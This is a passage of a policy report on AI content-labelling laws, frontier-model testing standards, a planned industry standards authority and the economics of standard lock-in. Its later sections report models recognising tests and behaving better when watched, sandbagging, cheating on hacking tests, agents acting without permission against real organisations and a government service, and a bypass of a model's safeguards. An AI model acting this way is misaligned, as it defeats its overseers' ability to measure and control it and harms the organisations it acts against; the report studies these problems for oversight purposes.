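Chinese institutions also control the technical details. In August 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued six guidelines on hidden labels, how to protect them, and how to detect AI content, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025).

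The rules are strict, but platforms may not follow them. A researcher could test this by uploading three copies of the same AI-generated video to each Chinese platform: one with the hidden label, one without the label but declared as AI-generated by the user, and one with neither. The rules require a different notice for each copy. The third copy would be the most revealing because the platform would have to detect the AI-generated content itself.

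### The EU's code of practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Fines for noncompliance can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

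The Act doesn't name a format. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, provides the details. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office drafted it after three rounds of consultation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports more than 187 participants. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the code adequate.

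Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that companies that sign the code generally agree to use both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single method is good enough. They also have to offer a free way to detect their marks and, where feasible, preserve marks in files that users feed into their systems. According to IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, C2PA's format is the only one that meets the criteria for signed metadata, although the code never mentions it.

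About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission's published list of signatories did not include TikTok, X or Adobe in September.

The requirements became looser in places during drafting. The second draft required images, audio and video to carry a watermark that the public could read, but Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the final code makes this one of several options. The final code also exempts text of under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) from watermarking. These changes don't prove that companies influenced the code, since short texts are hard to watermark. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports that Meta and Google both signed the code but warned about added complexity.

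The next technical decision could matter more. By 2 February 2027, companies that signed the code must give the public a way to find the right detector without trying every company's in turn. They can use a common industry standard or include a readable pointer to the detector in the content. If most of them chose the same watermarking system, its owner could gain considerable influence over detection across the industry.

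Under Article 50, organisations that use AI must also label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. But the Act's definition of these "deployers" leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who posts a fake video as a private joke has no duty under Article 50 to label it, and a platform doesn't acquire that duty just by hosting the video.

### California's law

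California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the state amended it on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law now covers every publicly accessible generator of images, video or audio. Before, it covered only those with more than a million monthly users. Providers must add a hidden disclosure that works with widely recognised industry standards and is extremely difficult to remove, but they no longer have to offer users a visible label.

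From 1 January 2027, AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data, show users any information it contains about AI and let them inspect it. Platforms may not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Camera and phone makers will have similar duties starting in 2028.

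The European and Californian rules are similar partly because their drafters learned from one another. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the European group on marking credit the Californian law with an "instrumental role" in their work.

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; older systems 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026; platforms 1 January 2027 |
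| Hidden mark | "AIGC" metadata field | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the voluntary code | Disclosure compatible with industry standards |
| Visible label | On many kinds of AI content | On deepfakes and some texts | From platforms, based on the hidden mark |
| Platforms that host content | Check, label and look for signs of AI | No duty under Article 50 for hosting alone | Detect, show and preserve the mark |

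### What reaches the viewer

In October 2025, The Washington Post tested whether social platforms preserve Content Credentials. Its reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that the file's credentials named OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube added a notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it. The notice described the clip as "altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

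One video can't show how often a platform makes mistakes. But platforms generally process uploads automatically, so a system that removed the credentials from this video probably removed them from many others. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

*Indicator*, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a much larger test. Over three weeks, its reporters published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly missed content made with theirs. The overall rate depends on which tools the reporters chose, so it doesn't measure the share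 of all AI content online that is labelled. The failures with in-house tools are harder to excuse, because the same company controlled both the tool and the platform.

Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main figures behind C2PA, told *Indicator* that many platforms read the format's data but sometimes use it only internally. The missing labels therefore don't always mean that the format has failed technically.

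Viewers who ask a chatbot for help may do no better. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a test of Sora videos by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. When the videos kept their visible watermark, Google's Gemini recognised all of them, but ChatGPT missed 7.5 percent and Grok 30 percent. Without the watermark, ChatGPT missed 92 percent, even though OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora.

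When labels do appear, they are effective at informing people that content is fake, according to research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage cited by The Washington Post.

The Post and *Indicator* ran their tests before the European and Californian duties began. Repeating the Post's test with the same file in early 2027 would be a good way to measure how California's rules affect platforms, especially if the reporters also uploaded the file from a country without such a law.

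### Can one file satisfy all three regimes?

A newly generated image could probably meet the Californian, EU and Chinese marking requirements at once. It would need a C2PA manifest with the details that California requires, including the provider, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. It would also need an invisible watermark for the EU's code, and the "AIGC" field and a visible label for China. These marks are compatible, but the generator would have to write the Chinese field before signing the manifest, because any later change to the file could break the hash.

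When someone uploads a signed image to a Chinese platform, China's rules require the platform to add its own name and reference number to the metadata, which changes the file. The old signature will then no longer match unless the signer left that part of the file out of the hash or the platform adds a new signed manifest. A user in California who later checked the image might see a tampering warning, although the platform had only obeyed Chinese law.

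Platforms also have to check more than one metadata field. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* notes that Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google already use an IPTC field to identify AI images, and that C2PA has adopted it. Software that reads only that field will miss images labelled only in the Chinese one.

Text is even harder to mark, because a signed manifest is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. The EU's marking rules cover text, unlike California's. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic described in August how it would mark text from its Claude models. In China, services that write text may have to add a visible notice.

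Many companies will probably produce a different version for each market. Users outside China have little reason to want a large label in the corner of every picture, and companies can program their software to add one only where the law requires it.

### The privacy objection

A signed record of when, where and with what device someone took a photograph could be dangerous. It might help the police identify a person who filmed a protest, or an employer find the source of a leaked picture.

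The reply to privacy concerns is that C2PA's format can prove where a file came from without naming the person who made it. The ordinary signature belongs to the tool or its maker. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, a companion specification, adds a person's identity as a separate statement. C2PA's guidance also lets people remove sensitive assertions, as long as the new manifest records that something is missing. JPEG Trust has a section on anonymisation. The EU's code discourages private information in the metadata, and California generally forbids verification tools to reveal personal information without consent.

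These protections address much of the concern about strangers reading a file, but they do less against a company or government with access to account records. California requires marks to include a time and a unique identifier, and China requires a unique number. If a provider also logs which user created each item, it could trace a file back to its creator even though the file doesn't contain the creator's name. Limiting how long providers may keep such logs would protect creators better, but that is a matter for privacy law more than for file formats.

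People who remove the record to protect themselves also risk being disbelieved. Bandara warns of a "potential dystopia" in which people distrust all content until someone proves it real. A genuine video of police violence could then lose credibility because the witness, with good reason, stayed anonymous.

### Who controls disclosure

C2PA's members have had success in getting their format adopted. Large AI companies build it into their generators, and the EU's code describes it so closely that most signatories will probably use it. But Google, Meta and Microsoft sat on the steering committee while platforms they owned removed the credentials from the Post's video. The standard allowed this, much as the 5G standard allowed operators to leave concealment off. Writing the format let C2PA's members define a valid record, but each platform still decided whether users would see it.

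Governments are now taking away part of platforms' power to decide whether to show this information. China did so without C2PA's format, and California will do so using it. In both cases, lawmakers set the legal duty and the penalty. If California's rules work, lawmakers will have control in the full sense, because platforms will have to show information that they had chosen not to show.

However, the Californian law does give standards bodies an advantage. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), platforms only have to act on data that is compatible with "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". A start-up with a better format can't demand that platforms preserve its marks until enough others have adopted the format. C2PA already calls itself a standards organisation, but its position would be harder to challenge if ISO published its specification.

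The same clause might help China. The Standardization Administration of China is clearly an established standards body, and its labelling standard is mandatory in a very large market. A Californian court might decide that the legislature did not mean this by "widely adopted". If the court decided that the standard did qualify, Instagram could have to preserve and display a label designed by Chinese regulators, even though no international committee had approved it.

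## Standards for testing advanced AI models

Testing whether a model can break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon is much harder than checking whether a social network labels an uploaded video, which anyone can do. The tester needs access to the model, people who know the subject, and enough computing power to run the model many times. Governments and companies increasingly want common standards for this work, but as Roberts and Ziosi argued in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), it is far from clear what the standards should cover, when to write them or who should write them.

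### The four parts of a test

A complete standard for testing a dangerous capability would specify what to measure, how to prompt and equip the model, how to score and report the results, and what score should trigger action. Each of these choices can change the outcome.

In 2026, Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, both compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Irregular's tests, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 percent with Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges. AISI tested the models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*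 (2026) reports that Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The difference between the same two models looks like steady progress on Irregular's test and a sudden leap on AISI's.

The tester also decides what tools the model gets, how long it may work and whether its safeguards stay on. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the result shows what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user could get it to do. AISI also found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable agents appeared and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

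Scoring can matter just as much. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10 percent. Another that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 65 percent, because the chance of failing all ten is about 35 percent. If the developer has promised stronger protections at 50 percent, the second laboratory's result would require them and the first's would not.

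Developers mostly choose that trigger themselves. Twelve of them had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In its first review, METR had found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help with biological weapons. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes recent models that crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which led their developers to apply stronger protections.

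### What the published documents fix

The second part of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing, TS 42119-2, lets testers choose their own techniques. A bank could use it to test a loan-scoring system, and a laboratory could use it to plan a hacking test. It does not list dangerous capabilities or set a pass mark. SC 42 has also worked on parts about generative AI and about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Those parts come closer to the tests that matter for advanced models, but someone would still need to decide which results are unacceptable.

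AILuminate, a benchmark that MLCommons first released in December 2024, tests a chatbot with about 12,000 prompts that the chatbot's developer has not seen. The prompts cover 12 categories of harm, from violent crime to unqualified professional advice. Other AI models judge the answers, and the chatbot gets one of five grades. "Good" means that it gives unsafe answers about as often as a set of reference models, and "excellent" requires fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand.

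The AILuminate benchmark specifies most of what ISO/IEC 42119-2 leaves open, but it measures how a chatbot answers ordinary prompts, so a model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses can score well even if it would greatly help someone who got past the refusal. Companies can release a model whatever its grade. Experts from Google, Meta and Microsoft helped develop AILuminate, so some of the companies whose models it grades had a say in the method.

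China's standard for generative AI services is the only one of these documents with a firm pass mark. A chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of questions, refuse at least 95 percent of a set that it should not answer, and refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. Most of the test concerns what a chatbot may say. A separate Chinese framework for AI safety, updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it doesn't set comparable tests for them.

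The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Their tests should draw out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could, and developers generally have to bring in independent evaluators. But developers choose the tests and propose their own levels of acceptable risk, which the Commission's AI Office can question. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and found that they agree on some points and differ on others.

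American guidance is voluntary. In a draft on the misuse of powerful models, first published in 2024, NIST asks developers to measure the risk before release but lets them decide how much risk to accept. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) added ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents during training and testing. The US government now calls such systems "super intelligence".

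NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures. If an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the actions count as instructed. Near-misses are defined separately. The document advises companies to restrict agents' network access, to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak security, and to work with independent auditors. With common definitions, companies could count incidents the same way. But the agencies left a common severity scale for later, so each company still decides which incidents are serious.

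| Document | What to measure | How to set up the model | Scoring | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Tester decides | General techniques | Tester decides | Not covered |
| AILuminate | 12 kinds of harmful answer | Fixed, hidden prompts | Five grades | Not covered |
| Chinese generative AI standard | Mainly forbidden content | Sample from a question bank | Share of acceptable answers | Below 90% fails |
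| EU code of practice | Four named risks | Principles only | Developer reports to the AI Office | Developer proposes |
| US practices of October 2026 | Incidents, not capabilities | Not covered | Severity scale left for later | Company decides |

None of the five sets a score on hacking or biology tests above which a model needs stronger protections. The test with the most precise pass mark is the one least related to catastrophic risk.

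### Inspect and the network of institutes

AISI has gained influence over testing without waiting for a standards committee. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should approach them, and a scoring method. The software logs each run, and another laboratory can repeat the test with the same settings, which is much of what people want from a testing standard.

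AISI later added a collection of ready-made tests, and in June 2026 it published a guide to the rest of its testing software. It recommends the guide as a "reference architecture" for organisations that want to build a similar institute. Inspect works a little like an interface standard, since each user benefits when others write tests in the same format. Inspect's developers choose its defaults, and many testers will keep them. Their control is still weak because anyone may copy and change the code, and AISI does not decide which tests other people run or what they do with the results.

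AISI also works with an international network of government institutes, founded in November 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Singapore, but not China. Members ran joint tests of AI agents in 2025. In February 2026 AISI published an account of what members had agreed on and which questions remained open, and they met again in Seoul in July to work on best practice. Like ISO standards, the results are not binding on members.

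*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that these institutes should bring their expertise to the formal standards bodies. It considered three groups that could do this: the countries that had signed a declaration on AI in Seoul, a group that included China, and a group open to the whole world. The network is closest to the first. A small group of countries with similar methods can agree faster, but a Chinese developer has little reason to accept a method that its government had no part in.

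### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a new American standards body to test the most advanced AI models before release. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed modelling it on FINRA, a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The new body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers would at first submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass it before developers could offer them in the United States.

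Hassabis wanted the body to revise its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own hidden tests. He hoped it would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Other developers had wanted the government to do more. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 proposed a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, as Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. (NIST has since renamed the centre.)

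The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the draft stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

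The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

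李's fuller account of that story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the authority's planned tasks. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test everything, but nobody had settled how CAISI and the authority would divide the work. The group was discussing candidates for senior posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but had not yet approached all of them.

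Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. If their models later crossed the authority's threshold, they might have to follow standards their competitors had written. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). One person with experience of an earlier industry group also doubted the plan, saying companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

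Hassabis's proposal addresses some of these objections. It would exempt models below the frontier, which should protect most start-ups and university researchers. Any developer whose model met the benchmarks could qualify as a frontier laboratory, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. These safeguards answer the objections well, but Hassabis proposed them for a body under federal supervision. The three companies have not publicly promised to keep them in a body that they run themselves.

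A bigger weakness in the comparison with FINRA is that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can't give their authority the same enforcement power. FINRA can fine a brokerage or expel it from the business because American law requires almost every firm that deals with the public to belong, and a federal agency checks FINRA's own rules. An AI developer that dislikes a test could leave the authority or refuse to join. Hassabis also suggested that the body might coordinate a slowdown in development. Without the government's involvement, that would be legally risky for competitors because it could look like an agreement to restrict supply.

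*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the American policy group ARI, proposes binding standards instead. A federal regulator would set them using evidence from industry and independent researchers, and could never lower a standard once it was in force. This would deal with companies that refuse to join, but it needs a law, and Congress had made little progress on AI before the November elections.

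By early December the three companies had apparently not announced a launch.

### Auditors by 31 December

While the new authority was still being planned, the White House obtained its own promises from companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI accord in September. A government task force on AI began work in October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to disclose incidents. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord.

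By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

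The deadline applies only to hiring, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract with auditors on December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the promises remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also describes the accord as nonbinding.

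The timing also favours the companies. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is supposed to certify auditors, but the six companies need to hire theirs before it is likely to exist. They can pick auditors whose methods they like, and those methods may become the starting point for any later standard. Management-system certificates have a similar problem, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. Still, Meta and Nvidia have accepted outside auditors even though their leaders resisted a standards body, and an auditor who finds something alarming may be hard to ignore.

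Auditors get little help from the government's own testing rules because the White House has not made them public. It finalised its voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) covers the complaints of smaller developers. Secrecy may stop developers from training their models to pass the tests, but it also gives an advantage to the companies the government has consulted.

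### Standards take years and models take months

European standards take about six years on average, and AISI's hacking tests show how much AI models can change in that time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, poorly defended company network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos soon completed every simulation AISI had.

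AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy, the hardest, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so twelve times out of twelve (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). A well-defended company might still have held out, because the network had no staff trying to stop the attack and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But the test had lost most of its value for telling strong models apart by the day AISI announced the result.

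AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time for this length at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Later models did better still. If a committee spent six years on a standard and the length kept doubling every eight months, models could handle tasks about 500 times as long by publication. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they could handle tasks about 40,000 times as long. Whether either trend will last that long is unknown, but a test of fixed difficulty would be useless well before publication if progress followed a similar path.

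A committee can keep a standard from becoming obsolete as models improve by standardising the testing method and letting others decide how hard the tests should be. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 does this. Whoever writes and replaces the tests then makes the more important decisions. Under Hassabis's proposal, that group could revise its tests 24 times in the six years it takes to develop an average European standard.

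### When a model recognises the test

Models are getting better at telling when they are being tested, and revising a fixed test faster does not solve that problem. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, researchers put an open-source agent in a closed environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, identified one of the human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

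A model that behaves better under test than in normal use can make a safety score meaningless. Suppose a model breaks its operator's rules in 10 percent of real tasks, but recognises 80 percent of test tasks and follows the rules in all of those. The test will show violations in only 2 percent of tasks, so the model will pass a standard that allows 3 percent. If its successor is just as unsafe but recognises 95 percent of test tasks, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 percent, and the developer could report in good faith that the model had become four times safer.

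In tests of ability, a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten ways of detecting it. A model that breaks into the simulated network Zero Energy has shown that it can, even if it knew the network was a simulation. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been sandbagging. Successes also need checking, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model that reaches the goal through a mistake in the test may get a score that exaggerates what it could do elsewhere.

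Testers can respond by making tests more like real work, reading records of what the model did and changing the tasks often. They can also keep the tasks secret, as MLCommons does with the prompts that decide AILuminate grades. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but it doesn't stop the model from detecting that it is being tested. It also conflicts with a main purpose of a standard, which is to let other laboratories repeat the work. A standard could publish the rules for writing, scoring and retiring tasks and give the tasks themselves to a trusted organisation. That organisation would have more influence over the results than the committee that wrote the rules.

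### Who can run the tests

Developers have the most influence over testing because they usually decide who gets access to a model and when. AISI found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. The public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked, even though one of the world's best-equipped testers had been involved.

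Outside testers also have to reveal their tests if they query a model through its owner's servers, because the owner can read their prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which an outside group, AVERI, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept its model secret. The method uses special hardware to show each side which program is running. It still requires some trust in Google, but if it works at a larger scale, developers will lose one of their better reasons for refusing access.

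Testing open models requires no such arrangement. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. A government can use the law to require testing of a closed model. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Australia plans to require outside evaluation of advanced models, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics service without permission. The United States has more direct leverage over its own developers, as it showed in June when it used export controls against Anthropic.

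A right of access is of little use without people who can design a good test and run it safely. Even AISI had to tighten its security after AI agents in a routine hacking test in 2026 took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Few governments have staff with this experience, so Australia may rely on British or American methods whatever its law requires.

Computing costs may be less of an obstacle than they seem, at least for a single test. AISI's median cost for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy was $168, so twelve runs would cost about $2,000. The cost grows quickly when testers try many tasks, models and time limits, and Hassabis expects a standards body to need a lot of money for computing and salaries. If developers provide most of that money, they will have a say in their testers' budget.

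The experts in SC 42 can still help by settling terms and methods that laboratories would otherwise reinvent. But a government that wants to affect how developers test their most dangerous models would probably gain more from hiring good testers and securing a legal right to access those models than from sending more delegates to the committee.

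## Which safety properties a standard can lock in

Some standards hold without inspectors or a legal right of access because anyone who departs from them is immediately worse off. A railway's track gauge is more valuable to it when more connecting railways use the same gauge, as *Path Dependence* explains, so the railway has its own reasons to match its neighbours. An AI developer that skips a safety test usually faces no such loss, because its model still works for every customer.

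### When users leave a standard

Suppose a company uses standard A and is thinking of moving to standard B. Let b be the benefit of a standard on its own, v the value of being compatible with every other user, n the share of users who have adopted the standard, and s the cost of switching. The company should switch only if:

b_B + v × n_B − s > b_A + v × n_A

Suppose B is the better standard, with a benefit of 3 compared with 0 for A. Compatibility with all users is worth 10, switching subtracts 1, and 90 percent of users are on A. The company gets 0 + 9 = 9 if it stays on A and 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 if it switches to B, so it stays even though it would prefer B.

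If all the users moved to B together, each would get 3 + 10 − 1 = 12 instead of the 9 they get now. They stay because nobody wants to go first. With these numbers, a user gains by switching only once more than 40 percent of users are on B.

The rule adapts the economist Brian Arthur's 1989 *model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. In that model, people arrive one at a time and weigh their own preference against the number who already use each technology. Once one technology is far enough ahead, every newcomer chooses it, and the chance order of arrival can determine which one gets ahead. Arthur's newcomers have nothing to switch from, so his model has no switching cost, s. Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* describes how switching costs and network effects can tie whole markets to early choices.

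A company stays on standard A because others use it, regardless of who wrote it. The author has control only if it can also decide how A changes, because users may then have to accept changes they dislike.

### When a company meets a safety duty

Many safety duties bring no network benefit. A company that looks only at money will comply with them when compliance costs less than the penalty times the chance of detection. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, multiplies the two as a first approximation of how strongly a punishment deters people, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100.

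Suppose a safety test costs 5 and the penalty for skipping it is 20. If the regulator catches 20 percent of the companies that skip the test, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so skipping is cheaper. At 30 percent, the expected penalty is 6, so the company does the test. The regulator has to catch more than 25 percent of offenders to make testing cheaper than skipping.

The regulator could raise the penalty instead, but if it catches only 2 percent of offenders, the penalty has to exceed 250, or fifty times the cost of the test. Stigler also points out that very heavy penalties for small offences leave nothing to deter larger ones. A developer that could lose its whole business over an incomplete form would risk nothing more by hiding a dangerous test result.

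Real developers also care about their reputations, and many of their staff care about safety, so some will comply even when the calculation favors not complying. The calculation matters most for the developers that care least about either, and those developers most need a rule.

A safety duty is easier to enforce when companies must meet it to connect to a network they need. Suppose that compatibility with the whole network is again worth 10, and that part of the network refuses to deal with companies that skip the test. If a tenth of the network refuses, a company that skips the test loses 1. Adding the expected penalty of 4 brings its loss to 5, which equals the cost of the test, so compliance is worthwhile if more than a tenth refuses. Browser makers used this kind of pressure to spread web encryption.

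### Agreeing on a choice and preventing cheating

In political science, Stein (1982) draws a similar line in *Coordination and collaboration* between international agreements where countries only need to settle on a common choice and those where each would gain by cheating. Stein calls an agreement self-enforcing only if breaking it immediately hurts the country that does so, even if no one retaliates. Other agreements need ways to monitor cheating and make members comply.

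Two AI developers might each have to decide whether to run long safety tests before a release. If both run them, each gains 3. If both skip them, each gains 1. If only one skips them, it gets to market first and gains 5, while its rival gains nothing. Whatever its rival does, each developer gains more by skipping the tests, so both skip them and gain 1. A standard that described the tests perfectly would not change this incentive.

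Countries can also quarrel over a self-enforcing standard, because they may all want a common standard but prefer different ones. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, studied such disputes over radio frequencies and telecommunications. Every country was better off with an agreement than without one, but many agreements would have worked, and the outcome depended mainly on the states' bargaining power. This is the best theoretical case for sending delegates to committees, and it applies where no country can manage alone, as with radio frequencies.

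Krasner also found that countries reached no agreement on some subjects, such as observing other countries from satellites, where power was uneven and countries did not share basic principles. AI safety may often be closer to this case, because a leading developer doesn't need a rival's consent to train or release a model.

### Four tests

The calculations suggest four questions to ask about a safety property.

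- Does it sit at an interface? If so, a company that ignores it may lose connections to others, and the network does some of the enforcing.
- Can outsiders check it? The chance of detection depends on this, and so does a partner's ability to refuse a connection.
- Will its definition stay valid for years? If not, users will have to replace the standard anyway, and inspectors may enforce something that no longer makes anyone safer.
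- Who bears the cost? A company needs little pressure to pay for its own protection, and much more to pay for the protection of strangers.

The table applies them to ten properties. The answers are judgements, and new technology could change several of them.

| Property | At an interface? | Can outsiders check? | Valid for years? | Who bears the cost? | What a standard could lock in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
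| Content-origin formats | Yes | Yes, in the file | Mostly | AI companies and platforms | The format, but not its display |
| Agent connection protocols | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Users, who also benefit | The protocol |
| Agent identity | Yes | Yes, if the other side asks | Not settled yet | Agent operators and services | Identity checks, if services demand them |
| Incident-report formats | Partly | The report, but not omissions | Mostly | The reporting company | The format, but not full reporting |
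| Test reporting | Partly | The form; results only with access | Partly | The developer | The form of the report |
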